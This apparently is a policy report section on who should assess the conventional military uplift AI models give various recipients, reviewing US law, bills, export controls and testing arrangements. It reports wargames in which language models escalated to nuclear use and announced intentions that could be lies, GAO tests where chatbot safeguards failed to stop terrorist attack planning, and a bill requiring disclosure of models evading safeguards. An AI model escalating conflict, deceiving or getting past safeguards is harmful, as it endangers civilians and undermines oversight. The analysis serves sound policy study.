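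Suppose an unmodified general-purpose model on an American developer's servers writes this software. The customer has its own drones, and a person picks every target. The table covers four kinds of customer for the software. Its entries are this report's own reading of the rules described above, not findings from the literature, and lawyers could reasonably dispute parts of that reading.

### One piece of software, four recipients

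| Recipient | Who must assess the uplift? | Who must act? | Who may do either? | Which duties ask something else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own state | No one | No one | The Pentagon, the federal testing centre, the developer | Pentagon lawyers check whether the drone is lawful |
| An ally or third state | No one | No one | The developer, the Commerce Department, the recipient | The recipient checks legality, if it has joined Additional Protocol I |
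| An adversary state | No one | The developer, if sanctions or the military-intelligence rule apply | The Commerce Department, the federal testing centre, the developer | The developer checks who the customer is |
| An armed group | Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, to a limited extent | The same developers, if they find an unacceptable risk; anyone who knows that the group is a listed terrorist organisation | Any developer, government testers and auditors | The developer checks for users under sanctions |

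When the Pentagon is the customer, nobody has to measure how much an AI model adds to its conventional military capability. Safety frameworks set no threshold for this kind of uplift, California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it do not cover it, and the Pentagon needs no export licence. Operational testers come closest to measuring it, since comparing a unit's new drones with its old ones would show the uplift. But their clearest duties concern major programmes, and code that a unit writes with a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a major programme.

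Nobody has to act either, because no rule limits how good an American drone may become. Pentagon lawyers can stop an unlawful drone, and senior officials would have to approve one that chose its own targets, but a higher hit rate would only make approval easier.

Both cells are empty for an ally or third state because the developer probably doesn't have to apply for a licence, so officials have no application to review or refuse. That would change if the developer's engineers fitted the software to the customer's drones, since the State Department would probably treat their work as a defence service. It would also change if an American company sold the customer finished armed drones, because officials would have to consider whether the sale might feed an arms race or a war.

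Rules on adversaries require developers to act, but not to measure the uplift. A developer must turn away customers in Iran however little they would gain, and must not knowingly support Chinese military intelligence. It is less clear whether the rules cover an ordinary Chinese army unit, because access to a hosted model may not count as an export. If the Chinese army downloads a model's published weights, nobody has to assess the uplift or do anything about it.

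Armed groups are the only recipients whose uplift anyone has something like a duty to assess. Developers that signed the EU's Code must consider whether their models help people acquire or spread non-CBRN weapons, although they can decide early that the risk isn't systemic. American law also makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a listed terrorist organisation, but a developer seldom knows who is using its model.

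Much of the remaining work on armed groups is voluntary. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, treats the post as part of a private arms-control system that answers to no outside body. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that government auditors also tested four leading chatbots, whose safeguards failed to stop investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks.

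The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His department also insists that no company may veto the department's lawful operations. The two positions are consistent if developers are responsible for what strangers do with their models and governments are responsible for what their own armies do with them. But then nobody is responsible for what an ally or third state does with them, because such a state is neither a stranger nor the government's own army.

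### Reasons to leave the cells empty

How strong an army should be is a political question. Democracies leave it to people whom voters can remove, and nobody elected the directors of an AI company. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic also took a practical danger seriously. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

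This is a strong argument against giving developers a duty to act, but a much weaker one against a duty to assess, because a legislature can't make an informed choice about a gain that nobody has measured. Some American legislators seem to want more information. Vincent reports that a bipartisan Senate bill would make the defence secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

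The appeal to democracy also assumes that elected officials make these decisions. That needs checking, because a purchasing office that receives a new model under an old contract may never ask them. And the argument applies only to a country's own forces. Americans can vote out the government that arms American troops, but people living within range of a partner country's drones may have no vote in the United States or in that country.

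A second argument is that militaries have their own reasons to learn what works, because trusting bad software can get soldiers killed and buying it can lose battles. Some evidence suggests that soldiers are less gullible than critics fear. In two experiments reported in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, and judged them more thoughtfully when the software explained them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US military academy at West Point with the general public, finds initial evidence that training reduces over-reliance on AI.

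Both studies concern how people treat a tool they already have, so neither shows that armies measure a tool before adopting it, which the argument requires. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give reasons to doubt that the Pentagon does. Its January strategy requires staff to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and it created a board that can waive any testing rule not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it named no office to carry out the checks and directed no money to them. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

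Thirty days is short, but a trial could fit. With 270 plans in each of two groups, roughly enough to detect a modest improvement in planning, the trial would need to complete 18 plans a day. The American military has the staff for that, but someone would have to assemble the teams and write the scenarios before the model came out. Kane and Chaudhry point out that rushing a model into use can defeat the purpose, because if nobody has worked out where it fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it.

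Defenders of the status quo can also point out that armies have bought lorries, telephones and spreadsheets for generations, and nobody made the manufacturers calculate how much stronger each purchase would make an army. On this view, a model that drafts letters and tidies supply tables looks like another office product.

Governments have, however, judged the military value of general-purpose technology when they feared who might get it. The United States restricted exports of encryption. Until 2000, it also deliberately made its satellite navigation signal less accurate for civilians, because enemies could use it too. The comparison with lorries also assumes that a product's military value changes slowly, whereas an army could switch to a much more capable AI model by changing a setting. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, Opus 5 hit its target nearly 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, a cheaper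 model from the same company.

The remaining argument is that if American developers had to assess and restrict military help while Chinese ones did not, China's army would gain. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues favour new rules for AI weapons but acknowledge that fear of losing an advantage makes policymakers resist acting alone. Developers reason similarly about themselves. Sofi quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI replied that a company which believes this ought to push for rules that bind everyone, and that Anthropic had done less of this than its own reasoning called for.

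The disadvantages of acting alone depend on what the duty requires. A study that runs while soldiers are using the model takes money and staff but causes no delay. A duty to restrict sales is riskier, above all with third states, because a government that Washington turns away can download a Chinese model instead. The effect of a refusal would depend on the task, since Kimi K3 came close to Opus 5 in some of Anthropic's drone tests and fell far behind in others. Officials who worry about rivals therefore have their own reason to want the measurements.

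### What a buyer's own tests leave out

Even a careful military tests only what a weapon does for its own side. Suppose country B has 100 missile launchers and needs 50 to deter an attack by its neighbour, A. With its old drones, A could destroy 30 launchers in a surprise attack, leaving 70. With better guidance software, it could destroy 60, leaving 40. A's testers would record that the drones hit twice as many targets. They would have no reason to record that B may now have to fire early in a crisis, before it loses the launchers it needs to deter A.

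The same software could also make war less likely. If B's troops can use it to stop A's vehicles at the border, an invasion becomes less attractive. A's purchasing office would learn little about which effect is larger by testing only its own drones.

RAND's Jim Mitre described larger versions of this problem to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide variety of mental tasks. One problem is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind. Another is a systemic shift, in which many small changes alter the balance between hiding and finding, between precise weapons and numerous ones, or between central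 and local command. Mitre argues that, historically, states that adopted a technology well gained more than those that invented it.

Drone software fits the second description much better. Armies have usually had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many crude ones, and good guidance code would make cheap drones accurate. No single sale would look decisive, so assessors would miss the change if they looked only for revolutionary weapons or reviewed each customer separately.

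RAND later published replies to such fears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection produced with the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in reality, while the rival used decoys and moved its forces unpredictably. Even a state with a huge conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

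Fearon's argument is persuasive for the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring for the others, most of which have no nuclear ally either. A conventional advantage that the United States or China could safely ignore might decide a war between two smaller neighbours.

False beliefs about military AI could also be dangerous. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, so fear of a decisive weapon could provoke a preventive attack even if the weapon were a fantasy. Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that quick and open progress might be safer. But Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety.

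If Mueller and Kreps are right, the lack of assessments is itself harmful, because a government has no reliable evidence to correct an exaggerated rumour. But an honest assessment could also confirm a rival's fears. Nobody has shown which would happen more often, and it probably depends on how large the real advantage is.

### Do models push towards escalation?

A model could also make war more likely by giving aggressive advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. Occasionally, the simulation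 replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

In King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games and threatened strategic strikes in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller attack or a warning that an accident then escalated.

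GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games, typically after threatening strategic strikes. A ministry that chose an adviser by counting wins would therefore have picked a model that escalated, and an ordinary performance test would have supported that choice.

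Payne suggests that these results may arise because training taught the models to escalate but not to give in. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from, since the classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats much more than accepting defeat. They add that games between models show how models behave but reveal little about crises that people control.

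League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation in Payne's wargame came from the game's design. In their own wargame, models found ways to avoid war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and then the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the models invent their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

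*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that the tendency is real but unstable. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, but no model chose actual use more than 1.9 percent of the time. When asked the same question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea.

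The gap between 1.9 percent and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it at least once. Payne's models still used nuclear weapons more often than that, perhaps because their games escalated over many turns. Newer models have since surpassed those in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

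For conventional uplift, the more useful finding is that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the stated goal and even the repetition of a question. A test of how quickly staff produce plans would not detect these changes. The Pentagon has a reason to care about them because it would suffer in an unwanted war, but so would the other country and its civilians, who have no say in which model the Pentagon buys.

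These experiments also exclude the people who would make the decision. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A commander might reject such advice, as the Israeli soldiers often did. An assessment would have to measure whether staff who use a model recommend more force than similar staff who don't, and no public study of a military system has done so.

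### Early knowledge, wide releases and secrecy

Developers usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Anthropic expects AI to speed up more military work, including in space and undersea warfare, and says it wants tests that give early warning. Customers can't run such tests until they have the model. This supports requiring developers to test a model's general skills before release, but not requiring them to predict what a particular brigade will gain from it.

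Developers also have a financial reason not to make these assessments. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Seventeen former officials from both parties have asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, warning that it will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). A supplier that voluntarily studied its customer's operations and disliked what it found would have to either accept it or object and risk losing business. So far the evidence is one company's experience, which doesn't show whether other developers have become more cautious.

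A single model release can also reach many armies in the same week. If 20 defence ministries subscribe to a hosted model, some of them may be preparing to fight each other. Their gains might cancel out, or they might favour whichever side attacks first. Each ministry can study its own gain, but only the developer has a list of all 20 customers. An arms maker also has a list of its customers, but it delivers over years and usually needs a government's permission for each sale, so officials have time to notice when two neighbours are buying the same missile.

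Secrecy makes voluntary checks harder to trust. Armies have good reasons to hide which targets their software misses, since an enemy could use that information to keep its vehicles from being detected. But secrecy also covers the Pentagon's findings on Minab and, as Tucker reports, safety measures that the White House was preparing with AI companies in August.

Legislators and inspectors with security clearance can see some of what the public can't, so secrecy doesn't prove that nobody is checking. But secrecy does weaken the argument from self-interest, because an army learns from its mistakes fastest when someone outside the responsible office can find out about them. A bad result is also easy to hide if no rule required the assessment.

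### Where the missing duty is hardest to defend

In some of these cases, the lack of a duty to assess does little harm. Officials don't need to measure uplift before they turn away an adversary, although they would need measurements to decide which models deserve special controls. Requiring a developer to hold back its own country's army would override an elected government. It is more troubling that no one has to assess how much models help the country's own forces, because the Pentagon wants good equipment and so has little reason to study how rivals and civilians might fare. But at least one government is clearly answerable for the result.

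When the air force of an ally or third state orders guided missiles, American law requires officials to consider the effect on the region. They do not have to consider anything if the same air force uses a hosted model to make its existing drones accurate. Congress wrote the main rules decades before a model could write guidance code, so the difference does not reflect a judgment that software is safer.

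Governments don't review every sale of boots or lorries, and it would be absurd to review every foreign ministry that uses a chatbot, since most of that use is paperwork. Deciding which uses to review requires some idea of how much they add to a state's military capability. If a trial found that a model raised a partner's drone hit rate from 40 to 42 percent, the lack of a duty to assess it would hardly matter. If the rate rose from 40 to 80 percent, the partner could destroy the same number of vehicles with half as many drones, and no official in Washington would have been required to consider the effect on its neighbours.

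## Who could be given the duty, and would it work?

An official in Washington could consider the effect on the neighbours only if the developer or the partner's army supplied the hit rates, since at present no one else can. Whoever gets a duty to assess conventional uplift needs such information, the authority to demand it, a reason to report candidly, and the power to act on what they find. Each candidate lacks at least one of these.

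### Developers

Developers could start soonest, because they can add conventional weapons to their safety frameworks without a new law. They also study a new model before any customer does. A useful threshold would name the users, the task and the level of help. Two invented examples show what a developer might write:

- **Weapon design:** with the model, five programmers who have never worked on weapons need only a month to write guidance software that hits moving vehicles as often as a specialist team's software does.
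- **Targeting:** with the model, a staff of 20 finds twice as many valid targets a day as it does with its existing tools, and makes no more errors per 100 targets.

A developer could test weapon design with hired programmers and a simulator, but it would need an army's help to test targeting.

One test per task would not be enough. In Anthropic's payload tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on 53 percent of flights against a camouflaged car that zigzagged among obstacles, and Opus 5 succeeded on 44 percent. Against a plain target in gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent and Mythos Preview on 4 percent. A threshold based on either setting alone could have flagged one model and missed the other.

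If a model crossed the threshold, the developer could tighten its filters for ordinary users. For an approved military customer, it might promise only to tell the government what it found. The developer would then have a duty to assess the model, but not the veto that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

If developers do the assessing, the main risk is that they won't be candid, because a developer that sells to armies has a stake in the result. A developer can also rewrite a voluntary framework whenever a threshold becomes inconvenient. California's penalties for breaking a published framework might not cover a promise about conventional weapons.

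The main objection is that restraint achieves little while other companies give similar models away. This is partly true, and the same tests can show where. Anthropic also tested GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on locating Twitter users from their posts. Its median error was 31.0 kilometres, almost the same as Sonnet 5's 31.3. Withholding Sonnet 5 from a foreign army would barely affect that army's ability to do this task. Anthropic says it will keep testing open-weight models to check how much restricting only closed models can improve safety.

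### A government tester

Companies can decline to test their models unless a legislature requires it. In June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed stronger federal testing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Under that plan, the federal testing centre would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which is closer to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

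OpenAI's plan would not create a duty to assess conventional uplift, because it covers only cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Congress could add conventional weapons to the list, but Khan's analysis suggests that the work would start slowly. The government has classified intelligence and secure computers, but it lacks workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing that would let testers use them to assess AI models. Agreeing on definitions could also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled. "Substantial military uplift" would probably be harder to define.

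The power to block a release is also poorly suited to conventional uplift, because it applies one decision to all users. Suppose the centre finds that a model doubles the number of targets any headquarters can find. Blocking the release would deny the model to American and allied forces as well as to enemies, while allowing it would let everyone use the model. A single decision makes sense for a model that helps people make nerve agents, but officials would want different conditions for different customers if a model helps with artillery.

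Some legislators already want testing to go beyond cyberattack. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that President Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity offered a blueprint for dealing with other national security risks from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). He also wanted agencies to consider self-improving AI in any voluntary tests. A bill described by MeriTalk would have the NSA director work with developers and national laboratories to assess what advanced AI can do in areas related to national security. That wording is broad enough to include conventional weapons. But the bill mostly concerns theft and sabotage, and it calls for two reports within a year, so it would not create regular tests of new models.

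A government tester can download a foreign open-weight model and study it without anyone's permission, but can't stop others from downloading it too. The usual reply is that early warning is still worth having, since an army that knows what a free model can do may have time to change its camouflage or jamming. An amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) also deals with foreign AI. It lists as a risk any AI that a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) steals, weaponises or develops in a way that seriously threatens national security. The same model used by a friendly army would not fit that description.

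### The buying military

An army has the best information about its own uplift, because it knows how its staff perform without a model and has the classified data. It can also stop using a tool that doesn't work. But it wants the uplift and has little reason to publicise the drawbacks. A duty to report to the legislature would partly correct this.

Congress has taken a step in that direction through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that the act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards and testing methods. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028.

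This comes closer than any other American rule to a duty to assess uplift for the country's own forces. Congress set no performance thresholds, so whether it becomes such a duty depends on the framework the team writes. The Pentagon will have to measure uplift if the framework makes it compare staff who use a model with staff who don't, but not if each model only has to reach a certain score.

The act also leaves out systems with few users, because a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies, but a special tool for one 20-person targeting cell does not. The deadline is also distant. If developers release a better model every four months, about three more generations will appear before the first assessments are due.

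The same act told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how such AI could affect American operations. It must also study where rivals' AI is heading and how to counter it (DefenseScoop, 2025). Covering both subjects in one report could help legislators see how one side's gains affect the other. But the act gave the committee no staff or money of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee had met.

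Next year's bill could add more. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare a version the full House had passed by mid-October with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a section on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

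A modest provision in the Senate draft, requiring the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects soldiers' essential skills, would be useful for measuring uplift. Suppose analysts find 40 targets a day without a model and 60 with one, a ratio of 1.5. After two years of relying on the model, they still find 60 with it but only 30 without it. The ratio has risen to 2, although the army is no stronger and is now worse off if the model fails. Testers would notice the decline if they had recorded the analysts' original skills.

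Other proposals focus on failures. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a programme for reporting AI that causes unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits or performs much worse than before. The programme would not cover a model that worked as planned and tripled the number of strikes.

In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a more demanding bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would cover AI that recommends targets for lethal operations, even when a person makes the final decision. A senior official would have to approve such a use in writing after realistic tests of its performance and effectiveness. The Pentagon would then have to give the armed services committees of Congress at least 15 days' notice, with a summary of the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours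 after deployment.

Congress would learn much more under this bill than it does now. But it might not learn how much the model had added, because the tests need not include staff working without the model. The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress only when it first deploys a category of AI. If it told Congress about a targeting assistant in 2027 and switched to a model twice as good in 2028, it could probably argue that it didn't have to give notice again.

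Commanders may object that reporting to legislators is slow and that the reports could leak. A law can address much of this by keeping the details classified. The 2026 act already does this for waivers of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, by requiring an unclassified notice to Congress and allowing a classified annex. A duty on the Pentagon could also cover open-weight models that it downloads for its own use, which a duty on contractors would miss if no contractor were involved. But a duty on the Pentagon would not cover models that other countries' armies use.

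### The Senate's insider-threat bill

In October 2026 Banks and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill that would place duties on the suppliers. According to Vincent, the defence secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the reporting rules. They would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 were each worth up to $200 million.

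| What a company must report | When |
|---|---|
| Security policies for its models, and who has access to their weights and training | Certify at least every 90 days that the information is accurate and complete |
| National security incidents, such as theft of model weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Material weaknesses in a model, or worrying behaviour by it | Within 7 days of finding that the issue is material |

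Companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted. The bill's stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon against risks from its contractors' security practices. Banks said rivals were trying to steal American technology, and he raised concerns in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* about Chinese nationals working for AI companies.

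The bill would therefore require a company to report that an engineer had copied a targeting model's weights, but not that a new version of the model let a headquarters strike twice as many targets. This is reasonable for a security bill, since the Pentagon wants better models and doesn't regard them as incidents. Congress could still use the reporting system to collect information about uplift if it added one more reporting requirement, for example for a large improvement in a model's performance on a list of military tasks.

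Gillibrand's June bill shows how that might work. It would require suppliers to report within seven days if they found that a model had become much better at cyberattack, or had capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons. It does not name conventional weapons, but it lists automated research "in national security domains", which might include weapon design.

The House has considered a weaker approach. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed that the Pentagon offer AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

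### Export officials

Only export officials are well placed to act when the customer is an ally or a third state. They already estimate what a friendly buyer would gain from some weapons, notably when a sale to another Middle Eastern state might reduce Israel's military advantage. A new rule could require them to do the same for AI models.

Instead of applying for a licence, a developer could notify officials when a foreign defence ministry sought to buy access to a model that had crossed a threshold for conventional uplift. Officials would have 30 days to object or set conditions, and otherwise the sale would go ahead. Officials would also learn from the notices when two hostile neighbours were buying the same model, which neither ministry would know.

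Officials would need to distinguish AI used for targeting from AI used for paperwork. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding which military AI needs extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, with or without human supervision. They wrote the criteria for weapons oversight, but the test would also work fairly well for exports. It would include a targeting assistant that an officer supervises and exclude a chatbot that drafts supply orders. It might miss a model that writes guidance code for engineers, because such a model doesn't advise on whom to attack.

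The strongest objection is commercial and diplomatic. Allies disliked losing access to Fable in June 2026, and a third state that has to wait for Washington can download a Chinese model the same day. Requiring a notice would cause much less friction than the Fable order did, and officials could let most sales proceed. They could object only if the American model was far better than the best free one at the customer's task.

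Officials would still depend on developers for the test results, and the officials' own government wants to sell American AI abroad. Congress could make officials more candid by requiring a written finding on the regional military balance, as it does for some arms sales. That requirement would not cover a model that a Chinese company supplied to the same customer.

### What the UN talks leave out

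A treaty could reach foreign suppliers, but current negotiations are limited to autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules for these weapons within two years. Reuters' *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The compromise left undecided whether the rules will be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

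The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting, notes that all 128 parties have to agree. Any one of them can therefore block a binding text, and the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

Even a strict agreement would leave out most conventional uplift. The talks concern weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, not models that plan campaigns, help officers choose targets or help engineers design missiles. An agreement also would not require anyone to study how a sale changes the balance between two countries. Supporters wanted the rules to cover varying degrees of autonomy, so a final text might include some systems in which human approval is only a formality.

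### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can see unreleased models, failed tests and versions without safeguards. They have less reason than the developer to present results favourably, unless they fear losing their access. However, they cannot see how an army performs without the model, and they can usually do no more than publish their findings, if their agreement with the developer allows it.

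OpenAI's June plan would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan notes that the auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, which leaves the same gap as the Illinois audit. The developer could also decide what to remove from its public reports. She suggests giving a regulator the complete reports in confidence, which would suit military results well.

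Critics might ask why a private group should know more about military AI than most legislators do. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories and thinks government assessors could cover them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Private evaluators would be more useful where the government has a stake in the result, such as when its own army is the customer. They can test open-weight models from any country, but a Chinese company has no obligation to give them access to its closed models.

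### Sharing the work

Developers and governments could divide the assessment, since developers know the models and governments know the armies. Before release, a developer would run a fixed set of tests on its model alone and send the results to the federal testing centre. If the scores were high enough, cleared government staff would run a controlled trial with soldiers on some of the tasks. The centre would give the full result to the legislature's defence committees and to export officials, and a short version to the developer.

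Parts of this already exist, but no rule requires anyone to put them together. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements allow it to give developers military test data, and a federal taskforce has had conventional military capabilities on its research list since 2024.

Even the short version could reveal military secrets. Suppose a developer knows that soldiers found 60 targets with its model, and the centre tells it that the uplift ratio was 1.5. The developer can work out that the soldiers found 40 without the model, which would be useful to an enemy. If the centre says only that the ratio was between 1.2 and 2, the unaided figure could be anything from 30 to 50. A range this broad protects the army but hides small changes, so legislators and inspectors with security clearance would still need the exact numbers. The government would also have to protect the developer's unreleased model from theft.

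Neither partner is fully candid, but each could catch some of the other's errors. If a developer reported that its model was weak and soldiers then did far better with it than expected, the centre would know that something was wrong with the developer's tests. A shared wish to make the sale would be harder to detect, which is a good reason to send the results to legislators who have no part in the contract.

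One objection is that the arrangement would draw developers deeper into military work and favour those on good terms with the Pentagon. Running it through the testing centre would help, since the centre has agreements with Anthropic and with several of the Pentagon's current suppliers. For a foreign open-weight model, the government could do the developer's part itself. The government would often have to guess a foreign army's baseline, although an ally might supply its own in return for better access.

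### Which recipients each option would cover

| Option | Developer's own state | Ally or third state | Adversary state | Armed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Assess general skills | Assess general skills; set terms of sale | Assess; block known users | Assess; block known users |
| Government tester | Assess | Assess | Assess, including open-weight models | Assess, including open-weight models |
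| Buying military's reports | Assess and act | Only if the recipient's own law requires it | None | None |
| Export officials | None | Assess and act | Act, as they already do | Act against known users |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Assess general skills | Assess general skills | Assess general skills | Assess general skills |
| Shared assessment | Assess uplift fully | Assess uplift if the recipient helps | Estimate uplift | Estimate uplift with civilian volunteers |

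For a state's own forces, reports to the legislature would cover both duties, and a shared assessment would make those reports more reliable. For an ally or third state, export officials would have to act on someone else's measurements. Developers remain the most important check on armed groups because they can sometimes detect and ban these groups. No option gives anyone control over an adversary or armed group that has already downloaded a model's weights, so developers would have to test a model before publishing its weights.
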